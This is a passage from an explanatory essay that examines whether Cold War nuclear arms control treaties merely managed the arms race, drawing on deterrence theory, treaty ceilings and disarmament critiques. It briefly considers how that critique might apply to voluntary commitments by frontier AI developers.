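# The critique that arms control managed arms races instead of stopping them, and its application to AI commitments

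## What arms control set out to do and what its critics say it did

In nuclear arms control, rival states agree to limit their nuclear weapons, or the testing and use of them, while remaining rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union began it in earnest after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The best-known agreements are the two from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of 1969 to 1979. According to *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984), the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, and the number of Soviet ones tripled. Disarmament campaigners and many scholars concluded that the agreements managed the arms race and did little to stop it. People who study artificial intelligence have recently begun to ask whether promises of restraint in AI will have the same result.

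### The weapons and the words

In an arms race, each rival builds weapons because of what the other has built or might build. The first round of SALT took place during one. While the diplomats talked, the Soviet Union went from around 1,000 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles that can reach another continent) to around 1,500, according to the US State Department's account in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The United States had added no long-range missiles since 1967, but it was putting more warheads on the ones it had.

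A warhead is a single nuclear explosive. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or bomber that delivers it. An American silo in 1967 was one launcher holding a missile with one warhead, so counting launchers was much the same as counting warheads. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) then let one missile carry several warheads and send each to its own target. The maximum was eight to ten per missile, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*. A country could stop building silos and still multiply the number of targets it could destroy. SALT mainly counted launchers, which satellites could photograph.

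An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to destroy incoming missiles. The Soviet Union had a small one around Moscow, and the United States had started work at two of a planned twelve sites. A government that fears its missiles will not get through such a system has a reason to build more of them.

Much of the later dispute depends on the difference between "arms control" and "disarmament". Disarmament is the reduction of weapons toward zero as a goal in itself. In the early 1950s academic specialists began to avoid the word because they thought it was vague and raised utopian hopes, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament*. They replaced it with "arms control", which had a different aim. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, gave the standard definition in 1961, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009)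 reprints. In their definition, enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in keeping down the costs and risks of competing, and in limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

That definition does not call for fewer weapons. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, left open whether rivals should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones, and added that such arms control might cost money instead of saving it. The 1963 hot line, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, was arms control in this sense, and it removed no weapons from either side. The 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles was a limited form of disarmament.

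An agreement could therefore achieve everything Schelling wanted and nothing a disarmament campaigner wanted. Evidence will not settle a dispute that is only about these aims. But the founders of arms control had also hoped for a calmer competition, and Miller, who measured the record against their hopes, found it disappointing. Schelling complained in 1985 that the talks had "gone off the tracks". According to Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, he objected that negotiators haggled over numbers of weapons and ignored the race in technology, in accuracy and in warheads per target. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, adds that governments also use negotiations to gain an advantage over a rival, and that they have usually pursued this together with stability and disarmament. An agreement can fail at one of these aims and succeed at another.

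### The treaties, 1963 to 2026

The main agreements, in order, were these:

- 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty ended its signatories' nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space. Testing went underground. More than half of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 came after the treaty, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.
- 1968: the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all parties accepted a duty to negotiate about disarmament.
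- 1972: SALT I, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow. One half, the ABM Treaty, allowed each side two ABM sites and no nationwide defence. The other half, the Interim Agreement, froze missile launchers for five years.
- 1974: the Vladivostok accord. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settled the outline of a second agreement with equal ceilings, a ceiling being the highest number of a weapon that an agreement allows. Soviet officials later told the Americans in private that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get it, Miller notes.
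- 1979: SALT II, which also limited bombers and missiles with MIRVs. Jimmy Carter gave up on Senate approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, yet both governments observed the limits until 1986.
- 1987: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
- 1991: the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) made deep cuts in long-range weapons.
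- 2010: New START, between the United States and Russia, set lower limits. It expired on 5 February 2026.

Little has followed New START. Washington never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, and Moscow then said it would respect them as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in November that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), which falls short of agreeing to a limit.

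The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes this as the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons. That is slightly oversimplified, because the Interim Agreement expired in 1977 and the Senate never approved SALT II. By 1984, as Miller observed, the superpowers had gone more than five years with no legally binding limit on their long-range offensive weapons. They still kept to ceilings that weren't legally binding for a good part of the Cold War.

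The disarmament duty of 1968 turns a moral complaint into something closer to a legal one. In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose text appears in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to bring about nuclear disarmament. Each must also pursue a treaty on general and complete disarmament under international control. The article requires states to pursue such measures but not to conclude any, as Cameron stresses, and it names no particular cut. Drawing on the scholar Matthew Harries, he argues that the clause helped non-nuclear states present their second-class status as a positive policy of peace. Together with a provision for review conferences, it also gave them a regular opportunity to ask what the nuclear powers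 had done, and for the next decade the answer was SALT.

### The critique as five claims

Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the Geneva disarmament talks for twelve years, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the two superpowers had conspired to institutionalize the arms race. As Kruzel (1978) summarized her case in a review, they adopted half-measures that gave an illusion of progress and kept the competition going. She called SALT I "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). Miller reported that by 1984 many American liberals had come to the same view, while many conservatives complained that SALT served as camouflage for a Soviet build-up. He interpreted the nuclear freeze movement, which brought half a million people into Central Park in the early 1980s, as a revolt against experts who managed the arms race instead of controlling it.

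Kruzel thought Myrdal was far too sure of herself. He objected that lowering the risk of war can conflict with lowering the destruction if war comes, and that a policymaker has to choose. This is a fair point about her goals, but it does not address her causal claim that the half-measures helped keep the arms race going.

That causal claim is really several claims, and they are easier to test apart:

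1. Ceilings matched existing plans. If negotiators set a limit at or above what the armed forces already meant to build, the limit takes nothing away. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the SALT II limits and both sides' projected programmes.
2. Agreements redirected competition. Redirection is the movement of competition from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free. The Interim Agreement froze launchers and was silent on MIRVs, and warheads multiplied.
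3. Talks bought new weapons. Governments fund some programmes as bargaining chips, that is, on the ground that they can trade them away later. They fund others to win over opponents at home. The US Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for SALT I conditional on a broad programme of new strategic weapons, as Miller recounts.
4. Agreements legitimized arsenals. Legitimation is the process by which an agreement makes a practice appear acceptable or responsible. Once two governments have signed a document permitting each of them well over a thousand missiles, a force of that size starts to look like an entitlement.
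5. Agreements drained the pressure for disarmament. The movement against nuclear weapons shrank sharply from the mid-1960s, and Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this partly to the 1963 test ban and the thaw in superpower relations, which persuaded many people that the danger had passed. It also blames exhaustion and the pull of the campaign against the Vietnam War.

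A critic can hold any one of these claims without the rest, and the first two are hard to reconcile. If the launcher ceilings didn't constrain anyone, they can hardly have pushed anyone into MIRVs. The American MIRV programme was also well under way before the signing in 1972. To keep both claims, the critic has to say that a ceiling constrained one side but not the other, or one kind of weapon but not another. The claims about legitimation and public pressure could be true even of a treaty that made real cuts.

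### The test: what would have happened anyway

Each of the five claims depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Suppose a country's warheads double while a treaty is in force. The treaty slowed the race if they would have tripled without it, had no effect if they would have doubled anyway, and sped up the race only if they would have grown by less. The doubling looks the same in all three cases, so growth under SALT does not show that SALT caused it.

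In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) defined the depth of a treaty as the distance between what it obliges states to do and what they would have done without it. They questioned the comfort taken from the finding that states nearly always obey the treaties they sign. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by the number of wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. States choose their treaties too, so perfect compliance may mean only that they chose easy ones. Downs and colleagues judged both SALT agreements shallow.

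Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with either the situation on the day of signing or the trend in the years before it. They admit that both stand-ins are crude, and the two can give very different results. On the State Department's figures, the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs in 1972 and was deploying some 200 more each year. A five-year freeze at that level changed nothing compared with the day of signing, but it meant forgoing about 1,000 missiles compared with the trend. Deciding which comparison is right requires evidence of what Soviet planners intended to do after 1972.

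Defenders of arms control must also compare the treaties with what would have happened without them. START cut long-range delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Those cuts look deep, but the Soviet Union collapsed in the year of the signing, and Downs and colleagues doubt that its earlier behaviour is a fair guide to what Russia would have done without a treaty. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that even if Moscow would have cut anyway, the treaties were not redundant, because they locked the cuts in place and let each side check on the other. Miller, though disappointed, also thought the limited competition of his day was considerably better than a completely unconstrained one, but nobody has observed the unconstrained competition needed for that comparison.

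Each claim needs different evidence. Testing the claim about ceilings requires the force plans that each side held before it signed. Testing the claim about redirection requires knowing whether money and engineers moved after the signing or had moved already. A weapon can be attributed to the talks only if it would have lacked the votes or the funds without them. There is at least a general finding on this point. *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) examined whether agreements lulled the United States into spending less on defence, and the review in *Foreign Affairs* summed up its evidence as pointing to "quite the contrary". The claims about legitimation and public pressure are the hardest to test, because there is no trend line for what people would otherwise have found acceptable.

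### Why people now ask this about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies compete openly to build them, encouraged by governments that also see themselves as rivals. Many of the limits these developers have accepted are voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company or state that no law enforces. Governments have added declarations at international summits, and some researchers want a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model. The old critique might carry over, since a company might promise only what it had already planned, or a limit on one ingredient of progress might shift effort to another. The parallel is imperfect because SALT covered objects that satellites could count and bound two governments rather than several companies. The lack of legal force also doesn't settle whether AI commitments can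 work, since Washington and Moscow observed SALT II for years without ratifying it. The nuclear record is useful because it is long and people have argued over it in detail, including over which of the five claims hold up.

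## The theory of stable deterrence and its disarmament critics

In all five claims, the large number of weapons that survived arms control counts against it. The people who invented arms control theorized that the number of weapons matters less than how well each side's weapons can destroy the other's. If they were right, an agreement could leave thousands of warheads in place and still make nuclear war much less likely.

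Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* and Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race* set out the theory in 1961. Members of the incoming Kennedy administration had copies of *Strategy and Arms Control* within weeks of the inauguration, according to Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026). The theory arguably provided the intellectual basis for the 1972 agreements.

### Why an enemy's missiles should survive

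Schelling and Halperin's premise was that the likelihood of war depends heavily on the weapons themselves and on what each side expects of them. The superpowers, they wrote, were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". Schelling had described this trap in his 1960 essay, where he argued that new weapons had increased the advantage of going first and left leaders almost no time to decide. Suppose two governments badly want to avoid war, but both know that whoever shoots first will destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground. A radar fault then gives each a reason to shoot, and each knows that the other has the same reason. They can end up in a war that neither wanted.

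The remedy is to make retaliation secure. If a country's forces can absorb a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker, its enemy gains nothing by striking first, and the country can wait to see whether an alarm is false. This condition is called crisis stability. Its peacetime counterpart is arms race stability, in which neither side can gain much by building more weapons. Together they make up strategic stability, although Gavin, citing the analyst James Acton, notes that its advocates have never agreed on a single definition.

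Some of the theory's conclusions sound perverse. A missile that can destroy a city but is too inaccurate to hit a silo is better than a precise one, because it deters an attack without tempting anyone to launch one. Schelling compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages. Under the theory, missile submarines are desirable because they are hard to find, but missile defences are not, which is why the ABM Treaty meant so much to the theory's followers. The theory doesn't require the two sides to trust each other. Schelling thought that pretending to trust the Russians would only get in the way, and he suggested that ancient despots, who hated each other but still exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass, may have understood the matter better.

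### The arithmetic of a first strike

Imagine two countries with 1,000 missiles each, all in silos. Every attacking warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it aims at. The result of a surprise attack depends on how many warheads each missile carries:

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the victim loses | Missiles the victim has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
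|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Three | 667 | 960 | 40 | 333 |

With one warhead per missile, an all-out attack leaves the attacker with no missiles, facing an enemy that has 200 left and a reason to retaliate. A smaller attack also costs the attacker more missiles than it destroys, because each missile fired destroys only 0.8 enemy missiles on average. By this count, even a government certain that war is coming should let the other side attack first.

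If each missile carries three warheads, the advantage shifts to the country that strikes first. To aim two warheads at each of the enemy's 1,000 silos, it needs 2,000 warheads, which fit on 667 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the country that waited has 40 missiles left. Each missile fired now destroys about 1.4 of the enemy's.

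Both countries have 1,000 launchers in both cases, so the cases are identical under a treaty that counts launchers, even though only one is stable. This is why the growth in warheads under SALT troubled stability theorists as much as disarmers.

The same arithmetic explains why stability theorists do not simply ask for fewer weapons. Suppose the two countries start with 1,000 single-warhead missiles each and agree to replace them with 100 three-warhead missiles each. Warheads fall by 70 percent, from 1,000 to 300 a side, and campaigners would have reason to celebrate. But 67 of the new missiles can destroy 96 of the enemy's 100 and leave 33 in reserve. The victim keeps four missiles, where its old force would have kept 200. (A cut to 100 single-warhead missiles would not have created this temptation, so the fault lies with the type of missile and not with cutting as such.)

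Arms race stability also depends on the number of warheads per missile. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos. To aim two warheads at every enemy silo, one of them would need 2,000 missiles. Building the extra thousand would take years, giving the rival time to respond. With three warheads per missile, each country can already target every enemy silo twice without having more missiles than its rival, so each has a reason to add silos or put missiles at sea. Schelling gave a similar example, in which each side feels safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. Knowing each other's totals could let both stop at a modest level, while not knowing could push both to build without limit. He added that actual weapons don't allow such a simple calculation.

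The calculations simplify a lot by assuming that two warheads aimed at one silo fail independently, that the victim does not launch while the attack is on its way, and that neither country has submarines or bombers. Even in the worst case, the 40 surviving missiles carry 120 warheads, enough to wreck any country on earth, so few leaders would see 333 missiles against 40 as a victory.

Strategists disagreed about how easily the balance could be upset. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought it was delicate and took constant work to maintain. Others thought that a few survivable weapons would deter anybody and that almost nothing could change this. Gavin points out that if stability comes easily, it is hard to see why the superpowers needed elaborate negotiations, and the United States might even have welcomed the Soviet Union wasting money on surplus missiles. The case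 for negotiated stability therefore needs a balance delicate enough to require treaties but sturdy enough for people to stake their lives on it. Such a balance may exist, but only within a fairly narrow range.

### What the founders themselves doubted

Bull came to arms control through his work in the 1950s for Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his disarmament campaigning. Bull's job was to read the records of the 1930s disarmament conferences, and he concluded that the great powers had never been close to a significant agreement.

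Bull defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", a definition that covered the character, deployment and use of weapons as well as their number. *Hedley Bull* (Krepon, 2012) reprints it with some of the book's conclusions. Bull held that arms races generally arise from political conflicts and subside with them, and that no technical device can keep politics out of a military balance. He agreed with Schelling that some kinds of weapons make a decision for war more likely, but he blamed the weapons less than Schelling did, and his approach addressed the political side of arms control as well as the technical side. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) argues that the logic of Cooperative Security, which shares important features with Bull's approach, suits this century better than strategic stability analysis does.

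Schelling's doubts were about treaties. Deciding whether a weapon is stabilizing takes expert analysis, and the analysis goes out of date. Both sides may welcome a satellite because it warns of an attack, then find a year later that it can also be used to pick targets for one. He thought it would be extraordinarily difficult, and perhaps impossible, to negotiate a detailed agreement on which forces met the test of stability. He put more hope in tacit restraint, where each side holds back for as long as the other does. His example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way, which both sides observed without a signed agreement. SALT took the approach he had warned about, with long negotiations over detailed definitions, so his 1985 complaint that the talks had gone wrong was consistent with what he had written 25 years before.

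### Three theories of what causes war

The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that a theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of why wars happen. Maurer takes up this remark in *The Purposes of Arms Control* and matches each of the three purposes to a different cause of war.

People who want disarmament blame influence groups, above all the military-industrial complex of armed forces, arms makers and their political allies. They argue that these groups lobby for confrontation and over time make violence seem normal, and that a good treaty weakens them. Since weakening them takes decades, disarmers often support even a small treaty if they see it as a step forward. Many praised the INF Treaty for this reason, though it was narrow.

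People who want stability blame weapons that give the attacker an advantage. They favour fixed, permanent limits on these weapons and tend to distrust partial measures, which leave part of the technical problem unsolved.

People who want advantage blame war on certain states, which they consider aggressive because of their ideology, institutions or ambitions. They think peace depends on keeping such states weaker than their neighbours, and they see a treaty as a temporary way to do that. Both parties can seek an advantage in the same treaty. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States secured a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, and Japan secured an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. Officials also combine the pursuit of advantage with other aims. In a 1969 memo to Nixon, his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped that SALT would preserve equality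 at worst "and a U.S. edge at best".

Disarmers and stability theorists disagree about what causes wars, as well as about values. A treaty that secures everyone's missile silos and keeps the arms makers in business removes the cause if vulnerable missiles bring about wars, but leaves it in place if arms makers and militarism do.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. The disarmament talks of the 1920s and 1930s failed to prevent the Second World War, and the superpowers avoided war with each other while heavily armed. Disarmers reply that the interwar talks never went far enough to test disarmament. Maurer notes that each theory also has a weak point. Arms industries may grow out of political conflicts instead of producing them. Governments may be unable to tell a stabilizing weapon from a destabilizing one. Scholars who agree that some states are more warlike than others disagree about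 which ones.

### Critics of the theory

Gavin attacks the theory's account of how wars begin. Schelling and his colleagues feared surprise attack, accidental war and local fights that spiral out of control, and they had Pearl Harbor and July 1914 in mind. Before Pearl Harbor, Washington had spent months making demands that both sides knew would probably lead to war, so only the place of the attack came as a surprise. In July 1914, mobilization timetables supposedly dragged Europe into a war nobody wanted, but most historians now attribute the war to deliberate political choices. Gavin concludes that the historical support for the theory is thin, though he grants that fear of a surprise attack made sense in the 1950s, before satellites. His criticism is strong, but nuclear missiles arrive in half an hour, much faster than the armies of 1914, so the past may be a poor guide here.

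His other objection concerns what governments wanted. The theory works only if both sides accept that they are vulnerable, and the United States never fully did. It had promised to defend West Germany against larger Soviet armies, and to make that promise believable it needed forces that could strike first. Schelling himself worked on both stable deterrence and nuclear threats. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling proposed that any use of nuclear weapons should serve to frighten the Soviet leadership and bargain with it, with the destruction of the target incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought this was foolish because each side would answer with a bigger salvo until one decided to launch a full first strike. Advice to win crises by making them more dangerous does not fit well with a theory that depends on secure retaliation and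 calm crises.

Other critics focus on how the pursuit of stability affects disarmament. Mutimer (2011) argues that negotiated arms control can limit and even reduce nuclear weapons, but that it "works against the overall elimination of arms". He treats it as a social practice with its own experts and routines, and draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how modern governments measure and regulate dangers to keep them within tolerable limits. A government that manages nuclear weapons in this way has no particular reason to give them up. In a 2009 speech in Prague, Barack Obama had committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons and proposed to begin with arms control. In Mutimer's view, New START continued the existing practice and was not a step towards that goal.

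Mutimer's argument is plausible and very hard to refute. Most people would count deep cuts as evidence against it, but he has already allowed for cuts, so only complete elimination would clearly prove him wrong. Supporting his claim would require comparing arms control with another route that would have led further toward disarmament, and none of the SALT-era nuclear rivals has tried one.

Cooper and Mutimer (2011), in *Arms Control for the 21st Century*, extend the criticism to the years after the Cold War. Cold War arms control at least rested on parity and shared vulnerability, but they argue that the newer practice pursues absolute security through an expanding range of measures aimed at "rogues, rebels and terrorists". They call this a form of global counter-insurgency, in which strong states impose arms control on others.

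By 1976 Bull had a related worry. He observed that the superpowers' agreements had limited the chances of nuclear war in a way that served their joint interest in "the existing distribution of power". He had not become an advocate of disarmament, and two years earlier he had told a conference in Canberra that there was little prospect of nuclear disarmament. But he had started to ask by what right a few mainly Western powers dominated international affairs. The theory of 1961 does not address that question, because it is about how to avoid war, not who benefits from the peace. Myrdal's charge that the superpowers had colluded is a similar criticism.

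Histories of strategy often describe a consensus around 1960 that limited arms control was more promising than comprehensive disarmament. In *Casting the atomic canon*, Egeland, Fraise and Taha (2021) object that this supposed consensus left out such prominent thinkers as Hans Morgenthau and Bertrand Russell. They add that arms companies, nuclear-armed governments and conservative foundations have funded much of the field's research. The source of funding does not change the results of first-strike calculations, but it could help explain why so many people were doing them and so few were working out how to verify a world without nuclear weapons.

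### The argument from luck

Defenders of deterrence can point out that no nuclear war has happened. Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear history in Paris, thinks they read too much into this. Pelopidas (2017), *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Pelopidas (2020), *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, adds that scholarship suffers from a survivability bias. Researchers can study only the crises that the world survived, which makes it tempting to conclude that somebody must have managed them well.

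The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence that deterrence is safe, because it would not be very surprising even if deterrence were alarmingly unsafe. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the world would still have about a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one. At 2 percent a year, the chance would be about 20 percent.

Some mainstream writers have moved in this direction. Egeland and colleagues compared editions of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, Lawrence Freedman's standard history. In the 2019 edition, Freedman and his coauthor Jeffrey Michaels dropped the earlier statement that the Cuban missile crisis was "successfully managed" and conceded that the world survived several close calls as much by luck as by management.

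The argument that luck has prevented nuclear war undermines complacency more than it undermines the 1961 theory of stable deterrence. Schelling wanted slow-reacting forces because he did not trust warning systems or leaders under pressure, and someone who believes that luck saved the world in 1962 has good reason to want them too. Kalanyos, in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, also suggests that experiences of nuclear luck can make decision-makers more careful. But better-designed forces only lower the yearly risk of nuclear war. If that risk stays above zero and the weapons remain for centuries, a war will probably happen eventually, and this is the disarmers' best reason for refusing to accept stable deterrence as a permanent arrangement.

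### Whether a disarmed world would stay disarmed

Schelling conceded that stable deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful world without arms, but he doubted that such a world would stay peaceful. People who have dismantled their weapons still know how to build them, and a small lead matters most when everyone else has nothing. Hiding 20 warheads gains a government very little against a rival with 1,000, but might let it dictate terms to a rival with none. Arms races could therefore be more violent when they start from a low level. Schelling thought Americans had stayed so calm about Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, because they already had so many weapons that no single Soviet achievement could upset the balance.

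He also argued that disarmers might be applying a double standard. If human institutions are good enough to abolish weapons and then prevent arms races forever, perhaps they are good enough to keep the peace with the weapons in place. This is a good point, but anyone who trusts governments to look after thousands of warheads indefinitely has little reason to call them incapable of policing a ban. A race to rearm would also leave weeks or months for talks, while a missile crisis can leave only minutes.

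Stability theorists must assume that governments can tell which weapons are dangerous, that they will give up the hope of winning, and that every future leader of every nuclear state will be cautious enough to be deterred. The last assumption seems less plausible as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. McDermott (2026) points out that many newer nuclear powers have personalistic regimes, whose leaders face few checks on their psychology. She includes overconfidence in her list of biases.

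Disarmers must assume that inspectors would catch a cheat in time, or that political conflict would fade enough that nobody would want to cheat. They must also assume that the world can pass safely through very low numbers on the way down. In the example above, a first strike with two warheads aimed at each silo has essentially no chance of destroying all 1,000 silos, but if there were only ten, it would destroy them all about two times in three. A disarmer can sensibly answer that the last ten missiles should be at sea, where nobody can aim at them, but this is itself an argument from the theory of stable deterrence.

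## Ceilings set at or above existing forces

The first of the five claims, that the SALT ceilings took nothing away, has to be tested against both the forces each side already had and those it meant to build. Existing forces are easier to start with because most of the numbers are public.

### The limits beside the forces

In this table a plus sign marks room to grow, and a minus sign marks a cut that the limit required.

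| Limit | Ceiling | US forces | US change | Soviet forces | Soviet change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972): land-based missiles | 1,054 US; 1,618 Soviet | 1,054 | 0 | 1,618 | 0 |
| SALT I: submarine missiles | 710 US; 950 Soviet | 656 | +54, by trade-in | 740 | +210, by trade-in |
| Vladivostok (1974): all launchers | 2,400 each | about 2,200 | about +200 | about 2,500 | about −100 |
| Vladivostok: missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 each | under 1,046 | over +274 | none | +1,320 |
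| SALT II (1979): all launchers, at first | 2,400 each | 2,283 | +117 | 2,504 | −104 |
| SALT II: all launchers, by the end of 1981 | 2,250 each | 2,283 | −33 | 2,504 | −254 |
| SALT II: missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 each | 1,049 | +271 | 752 | +568 |
| SALT II: missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 each | 1,046 | +154 | 752 | +448 |
| SALT II: land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 each | 550 | +270 | 608 | +212 |

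The land-based figures for SALT I come from Firmage and Henry's *Vladivostok and Beyond*, a 1975 law-journal article. They include silos still under construction, so the Soviet number is higher than the State Department's count of about 1,500 missiles. The submarine figures come from the agreement's protocol, as set out by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Secondary accounts disagree about them, and even the Department of Defense's own history, *SALT II*, gives the American ceiling as 744. The same history supplies the totals for Vladivostok, which are American estimates from autumn 1972. For SALT II, each government declared its forces on the day of signing, and the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces both declarations. The American figure of 1,046 missiles with MIRVs dates from that day, and the number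 in 1974 was lower.

Only the rows that limit total launchers show cuts, and nearly all of those cuts fall on the Soviet Union. The rows on MIRVs all leave room for growth. The critics' claim is therefore stronger for MIRVs, the weapons that stability theorists feared most, than for total launchers.

SALT I allowed less growth than its limits on submarine missiles suggest. To go above 656 submarine launchers, the United States had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one, and the Soviet Union had to do the same above 740. The combined total of land and sea launchers therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. A stability theorist would have welcomed any replacement of silos with submarines.

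The clearest exception to the claim is SALT II's 1981 ceiling of 2,250, which was lower than either side's force. The American cut of 33 was trivial, and because the treaty counted weapons in storage and mothballs, Washington could have scrapped bombers it had already retired. The Soviet cut of 254, the largest reduction in the SALT agreements, was about a tenth of the Soviet force. Each side could choose what to give up, and Moscow would presumably have picked its oldest launchers, but it would still have had to destroy them within the year. It never did, because SALT II never came into force. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Taunting Pandora* (1984), both governments kept within the limits on MIRVs, but the Soviet total stayed above the treaty's ceiling.

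### What each side had been planning

SALT I required almost no change to existing American plans. Firmage and Henry, drawing on Senate testimony by Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that the Interim Agreement constrained several Soviet programmes and no American ones. The United States had no active programme to add launchers before 1978. It wanted a new missile submarine, but the American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) gave 1978 or 1979 as the earliest possible date for one, after the five-year freeze was due to end. When the first Trident submarines arrived, the navy made room for them under the limits by dismantling six old Polaris boats that had already stopped serving as missile submarines.

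The Soviet Union, by contrast, was building fast. By Firmage and Henry's figures, it was adding about 128 submarine launchers a year and had shown that it could build 250 land-based missiles a year. Five more years at those rates would have given it 1,200 submarine launchers and nearly 2,800 land-based ones. SALT I allowed it up to 950 submarine launchers and 1,618 land-based ones, but it had to keep fewer than 1,618 land-based launchers if it wanted all 950 on submarines.

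The building rate doesn't show how many missiles the Soviets planned to build, though. The briefing notes included this caveat: "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers". There is some evidence for that. In October 1972 a CIA official told colleagues that the agency had confirmed the existence of a big new Soviet missile, and the Interim Agreement let Moscow put new missiles in its old silos if it didn't enlarge the silos much. With a better missile on the way, Soviet planners may have been ready to stop building silos for the old ones. The freeze probably prevented some Soviet building, but the figure of well over 1,000 missiles, which comes from extending the trend, is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

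The Vladivostok accord is the critics' best case. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, observed that the ceilings were high enough to allow most of the weapons both sides planned, and that they would not constrain either side until its forces had grown to reach them. Doty did not oppose arms control, and he thought the accord had settled several old disputes and could serve as a framework for real limits later.

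The ceiling on MIRVs was close to what the United States already planned to build. In the mid-1970s it was putting MIRVs on 550 Minuteman and 496 Poseidon missiles, and it reportedly planned to add 288 Trident missiles on 12 submarines. That made 1,334 missiles in total, and the two leaders agreed on a ceiling of 1,320. SALT II kept that number but applied it to bombers with cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead) as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later testified that SALT II would have only a "nominal" effect on the American programme.

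### Why equal ceilings come out high

Ordinary bargaining can produce high ceilings without the conspiracy between the superpowers that Myrdal suspected. SALT I left the Soviet Union with more launchers, so the next round of bargaining started from unequal forces. American officials had accepted the gap because the United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles, but they could not easily do so again. The next agreement was to be a treaty, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and officials believed the key senator was Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured large defence budgets. Nixon even let Jackson choose the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs at the talks.

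In an account kept at the Ford Library, Ford recalls that the two sides at the Vladivostok summit still had to settle the numbers, and whether to make them equal or let the Soviet Union have more launchers. They chose equal numbers, which, according to a document in the Reagan Library, met the demands of both Congress and the Defense Department.

Once the totals had to be equal, somebody had to choose a level. In 1972 the American officials who prepared for the talks had considered three: the American level of about 2,200 launchers, the Soviet level of about 2,500, and a much lower one of about 1,500. Each would have affected the two countries differently:

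- At 2,500, neither side would have to cut anything, and the United States could add 300.
- At 2,200, the Soviet Union would have to destroy 300 launchers and the United States none.
- At 1,500, the Soviet Union would have to destroy 1,000 and the United States 700.

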